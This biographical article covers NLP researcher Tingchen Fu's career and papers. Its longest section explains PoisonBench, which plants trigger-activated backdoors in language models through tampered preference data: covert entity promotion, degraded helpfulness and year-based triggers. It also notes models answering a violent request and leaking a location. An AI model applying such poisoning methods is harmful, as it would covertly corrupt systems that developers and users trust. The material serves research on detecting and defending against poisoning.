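# Tingchen Fu: from fine-tuning language models to AI safety research

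## Education, internships and affiliations

Tingchen Fu is an early-career researcher in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Fu studied at Renmin University of China in Beijing, worked first on dialogue systems and then on training large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), and in October 2024 began publishing on AI safety with Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford. Most of the public evidence about Fu's career comes from a personal homepage and the affiliations listed on Fu's papers. The homepage gives dates, but Fu seems to have stopped updating it in 2024. Most of the affiliations are undated, and some conflict.

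### How a language model is made

Most of Fu's papers since 2024 deal with some stage in making a language model, a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. In pre-training, developers run the network over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it doesn't yet work well as an assistant. It may follow a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

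Supervised fine-tuning deals with that problem. Developers collect example requests with good answers and train the model further on those. The arithmetic barely changes. For a request $x$ and an answer $y$ made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, training lowers the loss

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. The loss is low when the model gives every token of the good answer a high probability. But the model sees only good answers this way, and learns nothing about which of two passable answers people would rather have.

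Preference learning adds the comparison. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *POISONBENCH*, write each training example as a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$: a request, the answer that won a comparison, and the answer that lost it. The older way to train on such triples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, developers turn human preferences into a reward model, a second network that scores answers, and then train the language model to write answers that people prefer. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), does without the second network. It trains the language model directly on the loss

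$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model after fine-tuning, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. Each fraction measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. The loss falls when the winning answer's fraction grows relative to the losing answer's.

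Nothing in that formula checks whether the winner deserved to win. The training takes the labels as they come, and Fu and colleagues point out that a model's owner, who relies on hired annotators or on another company's model for the comparisons, usually can't trace where all of them came from. (Their paper is about what an attacker could do with that.)

Fu has used UltraFeedback, a public dataset, for both supervised fine-tuning and preference learning. It contains several answers to each prompt, with scores for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. To make pairs for preference learning, Fu and colleagues took the answer with the highest overall score as the winner and a random one of the others as the loser. In *Same Question, Different Words*, a paper on rewording users' requests, Fu and Barez (2025) kept only the winners because they needed only good examples for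 supervised fine-tuning.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, get a further round of training. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes two common routes. One is more supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions, often copied from a stronger model. The other is reinforcement learning in which a program grades the answers. This works because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, many reasoning tasks have outcomes that a computer can check. For example, the final answer to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong, so no human has to state a preference.

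### Renmin, Tencent and San Diego

According to Fu's homepage, Fu was an undergraduate in Renmin University's School of Information from September 2018 to June 2022. Honours from those years include China's National Scholarship in 2020 and 2021, an honourable mention in the 2019 Interdisciplinary Contest in Modeling, and the title of Outstanding Graduate in 2022. In September 2022 Fu began a master's degree at the university's Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence, advised by Xueliang Zhao and Rui Yan.

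Fu began working with Zhao and Yan before starting the master's. The entry *Tingchen Fu* in dblp, a public bibliography of computer science, lists two preprints from April 2022, when Fu was still an undergraduate. Zhao and Yan co-authored both, and Fu is first author of one. The two advisers remained Fu's closest collaborators for years afterwards. The author page *Tingchen Fu* in the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language technology, lists 14 papers, of which Yan co-authored nine and Zhao eight.

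From February 2023 to March 2024, Fu was an intern at the AI Lab of the Chinese internet company Tencent, where Lemao Liu was Fu's mentor and Deng Cai a close collaborator. Fu's work with Liu, too, seems to predate the internship, since the two shared a preprint in October 2022. From March to July 2024, Fu was a remote intern at the University of California San Diego, advised by Julian McAuley. A preprint by Fu, McAuley and two others followed in August 2024, which fits the internship dates on Fu's homepage. Fu also reviewed papers for two of the main machine learning conferences, NeurIPS in 2022 and 2023 and ICML in 2023.

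Fu writes on the homepage as a second-year master's student "actively seeking a PhD position in NLP starting at Fall 2025" (NLP is natural language processing), so it would be wrong to describe Fu as a doctoral student at Renmin in these years. The only public evidence for a Renmin doctorate is the university's name on later papers, which a master's student would also have listed.

Fu's self-description is best read as describing the first half of 2024. The page still had this text in August 2025, but its latest news item, about two papers accepted for a conference, is from May 2024. Parts of it are older still. In the opening paragraph Fu is "currently" an intern at Tencent, while the list of internships further down has that job ending in March 2024 and the San Diego one following it. The page has no end date for the master's degree and no information on how the search for a PhD place went.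 A start in September 2022 and a hoped-for doctorate from autumn 2025 would fit a three-year master's, which is common in China, but that is an inference from the two dates.

### Stated interests

Fu's stated general aim is "understanding and unleashing the full potential" of large language models. Fu's homepage lists three research interests: alignment of these models, training that needs less data or computing power, and understanding and reducing models' shortcomings. Fu's examples of shortcomings are social bias, privacy leakage (revealing private information, for instance from the training data) and hallucination (stating falsehoods as facts).

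Fu also uses the phrase "a fanatic believer on AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning a system that can do more or less any intellectual task at least as well as a person can, though definitions vary. Fu doesn't elaborate. The natural reading is enthusiasm: AGI is possible, perhaps coming, and worth working on. It isn't a statement about danger. Nor does the word "alignment" settle much by itself, because researchers in this field use it for the everyday job of getting a model to be helpful and do as it is told, as well as for worries about systems that escape human control. All of this predates Fu's first paper with Barez, and Fu has published no later statement of interests to set beside it. (The interests field on Fu's profile at Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, was still empty in June 2026.)

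### Oxford

Fazl Barez is a senior researcher who leads the Technical Safety and Governance Lab in information engineering at Oxford. According to the university's *Fazl Barez* profile page, Barez studies the internal mechanisms of neural networks to make advanced AI systems more transparent, reliable and controllable. This work includes looking for the causes of harmful behaviour, checking whether a model's written reasoning matches the computation behind it, and removing dangerous capabilities from models. Barez also teaches Oxford's courses on AI safety and alignment and on interpretability, and supervises students in the area. On some of the papers with Fu, Barez also lists outside affiliations, first WhiteBox and later Martian.

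No public document gives a start date for Fu's connection with Oxford. What there is instead is a run of author lines.

*PoisonBench*, the first paper by Fu and Barez together, appeared as a preprint in October 2024. The version published at ICML 2025 lists Fu at Renmin's Gaoling School. This doesn't establish where Fu was the previous autumn, but the dates of Fu's master's degree make Renmin by far the most likely answer. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) followed in January 2025, with 19 authors. Fu is listed second but has no affiliation mark, and Renmin is missing from the list of institutions. The omission may be a typesetting error, so it is not reliable evidence of Fu's affiliation.

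The clearest evidence that Fu interned at Oxford is in the March 2025 preprint of *Same Question, Different Words*, by Fu and Barez. A footnote to Fu's name reads "Work done during internship at University of Oxford", which places the internship at some point before March 2025. The footnote has no dates or department, and it is unclear whether Fu was ever in Oxford in person, since the San Diego internship was remote. Barez is the only other author and the one with an Oxford address, so Barez was probably the host. It is also unclear whether the two earlier papers came out of this internship. The Oxford Martin School, a research institute within the university, lists the preprint among its publications, but that is little evidence of Fu's status.

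Fu's later papers list different affiliations. A May 2025 study of reasoning models by Fu and colleagues again lists Fu at Renmin, with co-authors from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Fu and Barez's paper with the Oxford footnote also lists Fu at Renmin University of China in the version published in November 2025 in the proceedings of EMNLP, a language technology conference. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025), another paper with Barez as a co-author, was posted in October 2025. Its May 2026 version gives Fu's affiliation as the University of Oxford and doesn't mention an internship.

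Read together with the homepage, the Oxford affiliation of May 2026 could mean that Fu found the PhD place there, and the timing would fit. It could also reflect a research job, a visiting arrangement, or work left over from the internship. An author line doesn't establish which, because researchers use it to credit the institution where they did the work, the one they belong to when they submit, or the one they have since moved to, and conferences don't strictly enforce one practice. *Same Question, Different Words* lists Fu under Oxford in one version and Renmin in the other.

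Fu probably wasn't a member of the Technical Safety & Governance Lab in June 2026. The lab's website listed 12 people at that point, including graduate students, research assistants and even a visitor, but not Fu. Fu could still have been elsewhere in the university or have left the lab earlier, and the website may have been out of date.

As of December 2026, it is unknown where Fu works or studies, or whether Fu has started a doctorate. The dblp entry, which dates from June 2025, lists no affiliation, and neither does the ACL Anthology's page for *Tingchen Fu*, which runs to the summer of 2026 and includes two papers from that year. Hugging Face's *Tingchen Fu* profile links to the old homepage and lists no employer or degree. It shows Fu as a member of the site's Meta Llama group, which is not evidence of a job at Meta. The account was in use in June 2026, when Fu had just upvoted an article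 on a reinforcement learning algorithm, so Fu was evidently still following the field. Searches found no OpenReview, Google Scholar or GitHub profile, and no newer homepage.

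## Early research on dialogue and fine-tuning

Fu turned from dialogue systems to large language models during the Tencent internship. Fu's homepage lists six papers as co-first-authored, five of them about dialogue. Fu is also first author of the later papers on translation, fine-tuning and balancing helpfulness against harmlessness, which are not marked as co-first-authored.

### Choosing facts to suit the speaker

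Older dialogue systems used only the conversation so far and tended to give safe, empty replies. Knowledge-grounded dialogue was an attempt to fix this by also giving the system a set of sentences containing facts, from which it picks one to use in its reply. But several facts may fit equally well, and different people would bring up different ones. For example, one conversation in a dataset Fu helped build is about the film *The Hunt for Red October*, and the available facts include its critics' rating and its cast.

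Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *There Are a Thousand Hamlets in a Thousand People's Eyes*, therefore gave the system a "personal memory", a store of things the same person had written before. No existing dataset had both facts and memories, so they made one from Reddit posts of 2011 to mid-2015, with about 217,000 training conversations and 49,000 users. (They ran the posts through a paraphrasing tool to make them harder to trace.)

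The system works in steps. Given a conversation $c$, it scores the person's memories and samples one, $m$. It then scores the candidate facts in the light of that memory and samples a fact, $k$. In symbols,

$$p(m, k \mid c) = p(m \mid c)\; p(k \mid c, m)$$

GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, writes the reply from the conversation, the memory and the fact together.

Nobody had labelled which memory leads to which fact, and old Reddit posts are full of irrelevant chatter. A system trained in the obvious way could learn to ignore the memory, a failure that Fu and colleagues call "vanishing memory". To prevent this, they trained a second model in the opposite direction, to predict the memory from the chosen fact. When the forward model samples a memory and then a fact, its reward is the probability that the reverse model assigns to that same memory. If the memory had no influence on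 the choice of fact, the reverse model can't infer it from the fact, and the reward is low. The reverse model is rewarded in turn when the memory it predicts leads the forward model back to the right fact, approximated as the one that shares the most words with the person's actual reply.

The main result was the new system's score of 13.09 on BLEU-1, which measures how many of a reply's words also occur in the real one. The best rival system, which also had the memories but treated them as extra facts, scored 7.81. The new system's score fell to 6.79 without memories and to 8.58 without the reverse model, so the two-way training accounts for a good part of the gain. Human raters saw less of a difference, giving the new system 1.79 for coherence on a scale from 0 to 2, against 1.73 for the best rival. The system's top-ranked fact matched the stand-in label only about 18% of the time, so the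 problem of choosing the fact remained largely unsolved.

According to a footnote in this paper, Zhao designed the method and the algorithm, Fu implemented them and ran the experiments, and a coin flip decided whose name came first.

Several of Fu's other dialogue papers also start from the fact that a conversation can continue in more than one way. For *There Is No Standard Answer* (2022), Zhao, Fu and two colleagues built a dataset with more than one reference answer per conversation, and metrics to go with it. *Logic Unveils Truth, While Disguise Obscures It* (2023) is about systems that pick a reply from a list. Developers train these systems by contrasting the real reply with supposedly wrong ones, but some of those would also have been good replies, and Fu and colleagues devised a way to identify them during training. Fu is co-first author of both papers, and of *Delving into Global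 Dialogue Structures* (2023), on planning the course of a conversation, and *On the Compositional Generalization in Versatile Open-domain Dialogue* (2023), in which a network assembles specialised modules to produce each reply. According to the abstract in the ACL Anthology, the modular system outperformed the best supervised systems on four datasets with a tenth of the training data.

Fu had a smaller role in two 2022 papers led by Zhao, one on the style and structure of replies and one on a compact, faster dialogue model. Fu was first author of a survey, *Learning towards conversational AI*. The sixth co-first-authored paper, *SORTIE* (2023), is about describing tables in words.

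### Translation and hallucination

*The Reasonableness Behind Unreasonable Translation Capability of Large Language Model* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) came out of the Tencent internship and appeared at ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference. Language models can translate although nobody gives them a corpus of translated texts. An earlier explanation was that web pages contain stray sentences next to their translations, but Google's PaLM could still translate after researchers had removed these. Fu and colleagues looked for smaller fragments, such as a Chinese article that gives a newspaper's name in both languages. They trained a small model, BLOOM-560m, further on different kinds of text and scored its translations from English into Chinese. Training on word-level fragments brought the score to 72.5, on sentence pairs to 70.0, and on random web text, equal in amount to the word-level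 fragments, to 68.2. From Chinese into English, sentence pairs did slightly better than word-level fragments. The results show that these fragments, which are far more common on the web than sentence pairs, are enough to teach a good deal. They don't show that a fragment teaches as much as a sentence pair, because about three times as many training sequences contained word-level fragments. Even text with all the bilingual material removed left a faint ability to translate into Chinese, which vanished when Fu and colleagues replaced digits with words. Shared symbols seem to help the model begin to connect the two languages.

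Fu also contributed to a broad survey of hallucination in language models, first posted in September 2023. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reviews work on detecting, explaining and reducing false output. The journal version, which *Computational Linguistics* published in December 2025, distinguishes output that conflicts with the user's input, with the model's own earlier text, or with established facts. It defines factual hallucination broadly enough to include unverifiable statements, though Zhang and colleagues concede that some of these are harmless. Fu, who worked on the survey as a Tencent intern, is sixth of fifteen authors, which suggests a contributing rather than a leading role.

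### The alignment tax and merged models

In *Disperse-Then-Merge*, Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024) used supervised fine-tuning to train Meta's Llama-2 models on growing amounts of instruction data. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge, and BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, rose at first and then slipped. Researchers call this kind of loss the alignment tax.

The two popular explanations for the decline were that the data contained too many bad examples and that the model was forgetting what it had learned in pre-training. Fu and colleagues tested both in a pilot study. The decline persisted when they filtered out the low-quality examples, and also when they mixed in an equal amount of pre-training text to counter forgetting.

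They then looked at what the model was learning when the decline began. They cut the data into ten parts, trained on nine in turn and kept the tenth for checking. After each part, they divided the improvement on the training data by the improvement on the unseen data. The ratio started at about 1, meaning that nearly everything the model learned carried over to new examples, and ended near 20. Late in training, much of the improvement came from rare words and symbols. Fu and colleagues concluded that the model had begun to learn quirks of the dataset, and that this probably damaged its general abilities.

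That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the pilot study doesn't establish it. The ratio's denominator shrinks towards zero as the model runs out of general lessons to learn, so the ratio would climb steeply even if the model were picking up few new quirks. The study also shows only that quirks and falling scores appear at the same time, not that one causes the other.

The remedy has three steps. Split the instruction data at random into four parts. Fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each part. Then average the four sub-models, parameter by parameter:

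$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \sum_{j=1}^{4} \alpha_j \theta_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

As a toy calculation with invented numbers, suppose a model has five parameters, all starting at 0. One controls instruction-following, and each of the other four controls a quirk found in only one part of the data.

| | Instruction-following | Quirk A | Quirk B | Quirk C | Quirk D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
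| Sub-model 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sub-model 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Sub-model 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Sub-model 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Averaging fully preserves what the sub-models have in common and shrinks each quirk to a quarter. This is only the intuition, since real networks don't keep one parameter per habit. Averaging also dilutes a useful skill that only one sub-model has, just as much as it dilutes a quirk. This may be why random splitting, which gives every sub-model some of each kind of example, worked about as well as sorting the examples by topic.

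For the main test, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b, a model with seven billion parameters, on about 326,000 instruction examples. They compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning and six other methods. Two penalise changes to the parameters (L2-norm and EWC), one mixes in pre-training text (Replay), one selects the training data (Deita) and one adds specialised sub-networks (MoE). The last, Uniform Soup, also averages several models, but trains each on all the data with different settings.

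| Benchmark | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best of the six rivals | Disperse-Then-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 13.57 | 18.50 | 19.03 (Uniform Soup) | 20.62 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 45.96 | 49.74 | 50.24 (Uniform Soup) | 50.43 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 39.41 | 42.78 | 43.61 (L2-norm) | 44.46 |
| ARC-c (science questions) | 43.34 | 46.93 | 46.93 (EWC) | 48.72 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 31.40 | 32.80 | 33.20 (Uniform Soup) | 33.80 |
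| RACE (reading) | 39.52 | 40.57 | 41.43 (Deita) | 41.34 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.20 | 17.68 | 16.46 (L2-norm) | 18.29 |
| MBPP (programming) | 20.60 | 21.40 | 22.60 (L2-norm) | 23.60 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 24.85 | 25.83 | 28.52 (EWC) | 29.13 |

The new method came first on eight of the nine benchmarks and beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 1.6 points on average. The gain is more impressive for its consistency than its size, since on HumanEval it amounts to solving one more of the 164 problems. Ordinary fine-tuning also left Llama-2-7b better than the base model on every benchmark, so the "tax" here is a loss compared with the peak. With Mistral-7b, however, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the mathematics score below the base model's, from 39.95 to 38.51, while splitting and merging raised it to 43.52.

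Each of the four sub-models made some mistakes on MMLU that the other three didn't, and the merged model got most of those questions right. This fits the hypothesis that merging removes the quirks of individual models, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that combining models usually works better than using any one of them. When Fu and colleagues kept the four models separate and combined their predictions, the MMLU score was 50.39, almost the same as the merged model's. Merging still has a practical advantage, since running one model takes a quarter as much computation as running four.

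All this is history as far as the scores go, but weight merging itself has become ordinary engineering. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, call it a mainstream component of language model development. They also explain why such a crude operation works at all. Copies fine-tuned from one base model usually stay in the same low-lying region of the loss surface, so the point halfway between them is low too. For two models, if the loss surface is smooth enough and both have nearly finished training, the harm has an upper limit:

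$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{avg}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1) + \mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big) \le \tfrac{L}{8}\,\lVert \theta_1 - \theta_2 \rVert^2$$

The left side is the extra loss from averaging, and $L$ limits how sharply the loss surface can curve. The closer the two models are, the less averaging can raise the loss.

Developers now mostly merge models for a different purpose, to combine specialists. The AI company Cohere made this a core part of training its Command A model. According to *Command A* (2025), separate teams train experts in different skills and then merge them into one model. This is a harder case than Fu's because the goal is to keep what only one model has learned. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026), a study of image classifiers, found that merging works when the fine-tuning changes point in similar directions and fails when they conflict. In the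 experiments on AI agents in *ACLArena* (2026), performance also varied greatly with how much weight each specialist got. Some developers avoid averaging altogether. According to *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 learned from text that specialist models had written.

Researchers also still use merging to reduce the alignment tax. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) cite Fu's paper among earlier remedies. They averaged models from before and after alignment training, which had made the models badly overconfident. For the larger Gemma 3 models, the best averaged model was over four points more accurate than the aligned version on a hard knowledge test, and its confidence was more realistic. But toxic output increased as the unaligned model's share of the average grew. Fu's method doesn't have that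 problem, since all four of its sub-models have been fine-tuned.

### Balancing helpfulness against harmlessness

Fu's next paper, from the San Diego internship, is about the conflict between making a model helpful and making it harmless. In *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, Fu, Hou and colleagues (2024) found that more helpful answers from Microsoft's small Phi-2 model tended to be less harmless, with correlations of −0.51 and −0.61 on two datasets. Different users may want a different balance between the two. Earlier methods trained a model for every balance or every objective, or one model that had to be retrained whenever someone added an objective. Fu and colleagues wanted to avoid training any model. Their paper appeared at NAACL 2025, a language technology conference, with Fu as first author and Julian McAuley and Rui Yan as joint senior authors.

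The method, MCA, needs two prompts for each objective, an expert prompt to elicit a quality and an adversarial prompt to elicit its opposite. For helpfulness, the expert prompt tells the model to give examples and anticipate follow-up questions, while the adversarial prompt tells it to give the bare minimum. To write the prompts, Fu and colleagues had a larger model produce better and worse answers over three rounds, as judged by a reward model, and then describe the difference.

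The contrast takes place as the model writes. For every possible next token $y_t$, the method computes

$$p(y_t) \propto \sum_i w_i\, \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, z_i^{+}, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, z_i^{-}, y_{<t})}$$

where $x$ is the request, $z_i^{+}$ and $z_i^{-}$ are the expert and adversarial prompts for objective $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight the user gives that objective. The fraction is large for tokens that the expert prompt makes likely and the adversarial prompt makes unlikely.

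In an invented example, the model's first word can be "Sure" or "Sorry". "Sure" has a ratio of 3 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness, while "Sorry" has 0.25 and 3. With weights of 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on harmlessness, "Sure" gets 2.74 and "Sorry" 0.53, so the model outputs "Sure" 84% of the time. Swapping the weights lowers that to about 20%. A nonsense token can have a high ratio just because it is less unlikely under one prompt than the other, so the method drops any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability under the expert prompt. The method avoids training but needs extra computation for every token, since the model has to run under several prompts.

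Fu and colleagues used the Pareto front to judge the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. A setting is on the front if no other setting does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. A good method gives a front that lies far out and has points spread along it, so that users can choose between different balances. Varying MCA's weights turned the single point of an ordinary model into such a front, for both Phi-2 and Llama-2-7b. MCA also pushed the fronts of three earlier methods outwards when combined with them. Leaving out the adversarial prompts gave a worse front.

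When Fu and colleagues targeted one objective at a time, Phi-2's reward on one dataset rose from 1.43 to 1.76 for helpfulness and from −0.53 to −0.20 for harmlessness. For Llama-2-7b, prompting was much less effective than training. MCA raised its helpfulness from 0.47 to 1.03, while reinforcement learning reached 2.68. On the other dataset, the fine-tuned versions of Phi-2 and Llama-2-7b have the same two scores with MCA. This may be a copying error, so those figures deserve little weight.

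The scores come from reward models that agree with human preferences only about three-quarters of the time, and a useless reply can still score well. When Llama-2-7b was asked how to hurt someone with an ice pick, with a weight of 0.9 on harmlessness, it replied "Hi there", which got a high harmlessness score. With 0.9 on helpfulness, it answered the question. When Phi-2 was asked for a baseball player's home address, it gave at least a rough location even when harmlessness had most of the weight.

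## Poisoned training data and machine unlearning

Fu's first two papers with Barez were *PoisonBench* (2024) and *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025). For *PoisonBench*, Fu and five co-authors tampered with preference data to see how far this could change a model's behaviour. The second paper is about the opposite task, removing something a model has learned in training. *PoisonBench* lists Fu and Barez as core contributors, while Fu had a smaller role in the unlearning paper.

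### Two ways to tamper with preferences

Preference learning doesn't check its labels, so whoever supplies them has some control over the resulting model. Fu and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter a small share of the preference pairs and pay for a commercial language model to help write them, but can't touch the supervised fine-tuning that comes first. The attacker wants to plant a backdoor by ending every altered request with the same short trigger. The trained model should misbehave when the trigger appears and otherwise act normally, so that ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor.

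In the first test, content injection, the attacker wants the model to mention a chosen entity, as covert advertising or propaganda. Fu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, add the entity to the preferred answer while changing as little else as possible. They used four entities (Tesla, Starbucks, Trump and immigration) and altered 3% of HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of about 161,000 training pairs.

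The second test, alignment deterioration, lowers one quality of the model's answers: helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty or instruction-following. The attacker finds existing pairs in which one answer is much better on the chosen quality and swaps the labels, so that the worse answer is marked as preferred. To hide the swap, Fu and colleagues chose pairs whose answers were about equally good overall. In the pairs they altered for honesty, the newly preferred answers averaged 2.10 for honesty and the newly rejected ones 4.41, but the overall scores were close, at 12.90 and 13.26. The altered pairs made up 5% of UltraFeedback.

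That makes eight scenarios, and Fu and colleagues ran all of them on 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using DPO for the preference learning. They gave each model a score for attack success (AS) and one for stealthiness (SS):

$$\text{AS} = f_{\text{trigger}} - f_{\text{clean}}, \qquad \text{SS} = 1 - \lvert f_{\text{no trigger}} - f_{\text{clean}} \rvert$$

Here $f_{\text{trigger}}$ is how often the poisoned model mentions the entity when the trigger is present, $f_{\text{no trigger}}$ is how often it does so without the trigger, and $f_{\text{clean}}$ is the frequency for a model trained the same way on untouched data. The overall score is the average attack success over the four entities multiplied by the average stealthiness. For Qwen-2.5-14b, this is 78.27% × 99.88% = 78.18%. In the second test, attack success is how far the trigger lowers a reward model's score for the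 chosen quality, compared with the clean model.

Nearly all the stealthiness scores are above 97%, but a poisoned model can score that high and still mention Tesla far more often than a clean one, even without the trigger. The clean version of Llama-3-8b mentioned Tesla in 5 of 8,552 test answers. The poisoned version had a stealthiness of 99.53%, which works out at about 45 mentions without the trigger, nine times as many. A developer who counted mentions of Tesla would notice the increase, but wouldn't know to count them.

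### Which models were vulnerable

The overall scores for the six model families with more than one size are as follows (B stands for billion parameters, and a higher score is better for the attacker):

| Model | Mentioning an entity | Lowering a quality |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B | 7.82 | 16.12 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B | 28.76 | 23.13 |
| Qwen-2.5, 3B | 15.56 | 27.12 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7B | 30.76 | 27.34 |
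| Qwen-2.5, 14B | 78.18 | 30.65 |
| Qwen-2.5, 32B | 53.97 | 33.12 |
| Qwen-1.5, 4B | 36.46 | 24.18 |
| Qwen-1.5, 14B | 81.34 | 28.42 |
| Llama-2, 7B | 65.49 | 19.98 |
| Llama-2, 13B | 11.10 | 23.79 |
| OLMo, 1B | 9.70 | 13.02 |
| OLMo, 7B | 15.01 | 17.19 |
| Gemma-2, 2B | 10.45 | 20.02 |
| Gemma-2, 9B | 8.80 | 24.64 |
| Yi-1.5, 6B | 2.29 | 23.78 |
| Yi-1.5, 9B | 0.67 | 26.65 |

Size alone doesn't protect a model from content injection. Qwen-2.5 became far more vulnerable between 7B and 14B and then somewhat less so at 32B, while Llama-2 went from very vulnerable at 7B to fairly resistant at 13B. But the individual scores are fragile. Nearly two-thirds of Qwen-2.5's drop in vulnerability from 14B to 32B comes from a single entity, immigration. The poison also still affected the 13B Llama-2 model, which learned to mention Starbucks without fully tying this to the trigger. Its stealthiness for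 Starbucks was only 83.76%, so it mentioned the company in about 16% of its ordinary answers.

The choice of trigger matters even more. The attack success for Tesla on Llama-3-8b was 5.61% with the main trigger, an everyday sentence, and 96.57% with a trigger that looked out of place in the conversation. A low score in the table is therefore evidence that a model resists one trigger, but not that it resists poisoning in general.

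The quality-lowering attack became stronger with model size in all six families, partly because larger models started with higher scores. On helpfulness, the clean 0.5B Qwen-2.5 model scored 45.98 and the clean 14B model scored 65.08, and the trigger lowered these scores to about 10 and 12.

Across the 22 models, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points and instruction-following by 15 to 48, but truthfulness fell by at most about 20 points and honesty by at most 12. Fu and colleagues take this to mean that truthfulness and honesty are more robust. The labels may also help explain the smaller drops. In one of the pairs altered for honesty, the user asks for a summary of a hypothetical book. One answer makes up a plot and has an honesty score of 1, while the other objects that the book doesn't exist and has a score of 5. Rewarding the first answer does little to teach a model to lie, because the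 user asked for something made up.

Fu and colleagues also varied the share of altered data from 0.01% to 5% and found a log-linear relation with the entity's frequency. For Tesla and Llama-3-8b, with $r$ as the altered share, the fitted line is

$$\ln f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

so each extra percentage point of altered data multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model's behaviour substantially. Their own formula doesn't support this. Altering 0.1% of the data would raise the frequency by about 15%, or one extra mention in 8,552 answers. The relation also has to break down at the other end, because the line for Trump in the same model passes 100% when the altered share is only about 2.7%.

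### Unseen triggers and defences

A backdoor can also spread to triggers absent from the training data. Fu and colleagues labelled every request with a year, 2022 or 2023 for clean pairs and 2024 or 2025 for altered ones. Llama-3-8b then scored about 63 for helpfulness on requests labelled 2020 to 2023, and about 27 on those labelled 2024 or 2025. For 2026 and 2027, which weren't in the training data, it scored 28 and 32. The model had evidently learned something like "from 2024 onwards", so a developer who found and blocked the two poisoned years would still have a backdoored model. Reworded versions of the everyday trigger were much less effective, lowering helpfulness by 2 to 19 points, compared with 48 for the original wording.

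Fu and colleagues call the result with the years a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and differently after release. That is a stretch, because the worry is that a model might hide aims of its own, whereas here the researchers trained both the bad behaviour and its cue into the model.

Two methods of removing the backdoor worked well. With the trigger present, the poisoned Llama-3-8b mentioned Trump in 7,397 of 8,552 answers. Further fine-tuning on triggered requests with normal answers reduced this to 18. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method that treats the poisoned answers as the rejected answers in a comparison, reduced it to 0. This is too low, since the clean model had 36 mentions. But the first method requires knowing the trigger and the second requires having the poisoned examples, so a developer would have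 to do most of the investigation before using either.

Of the defences that don't need this knowledge, filtering was the most effective. It reduced the loss of helpfulness in Llama-3-8b from 48 points to 8, but Fu and colleagues had to discard nine-tenths of the preference data, keeping only the examples with the best scores for instruction-following. Screening the model's answers with a safety classifier achieved almost nothing, probably because an unhelpful answer isn't unsafe. Changing the preference learning algorithm didn't solve the problem either. In a test on Llama-2-7b, the average attack success was 29.96 with DPO, 28.59 with a variant designed to handle wrong labels, and 22.69 with the most resistant of the four alternatives.

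### The share or the number of poisoned examples

*PoisonBench* reports results by the share of training data that is poisoned, like most work on poisoning at the time. In a dataset of fixed size, a larger share also means a larger number of poisoned pairs (3% of HH-RLHF is about 4,800), so the experiments can't separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. They pre-trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text, and planted a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger. A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough. With 250, the attack worked on every model size,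 although they made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest's. The number also mattered more than the share in supervised fine-tuning, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

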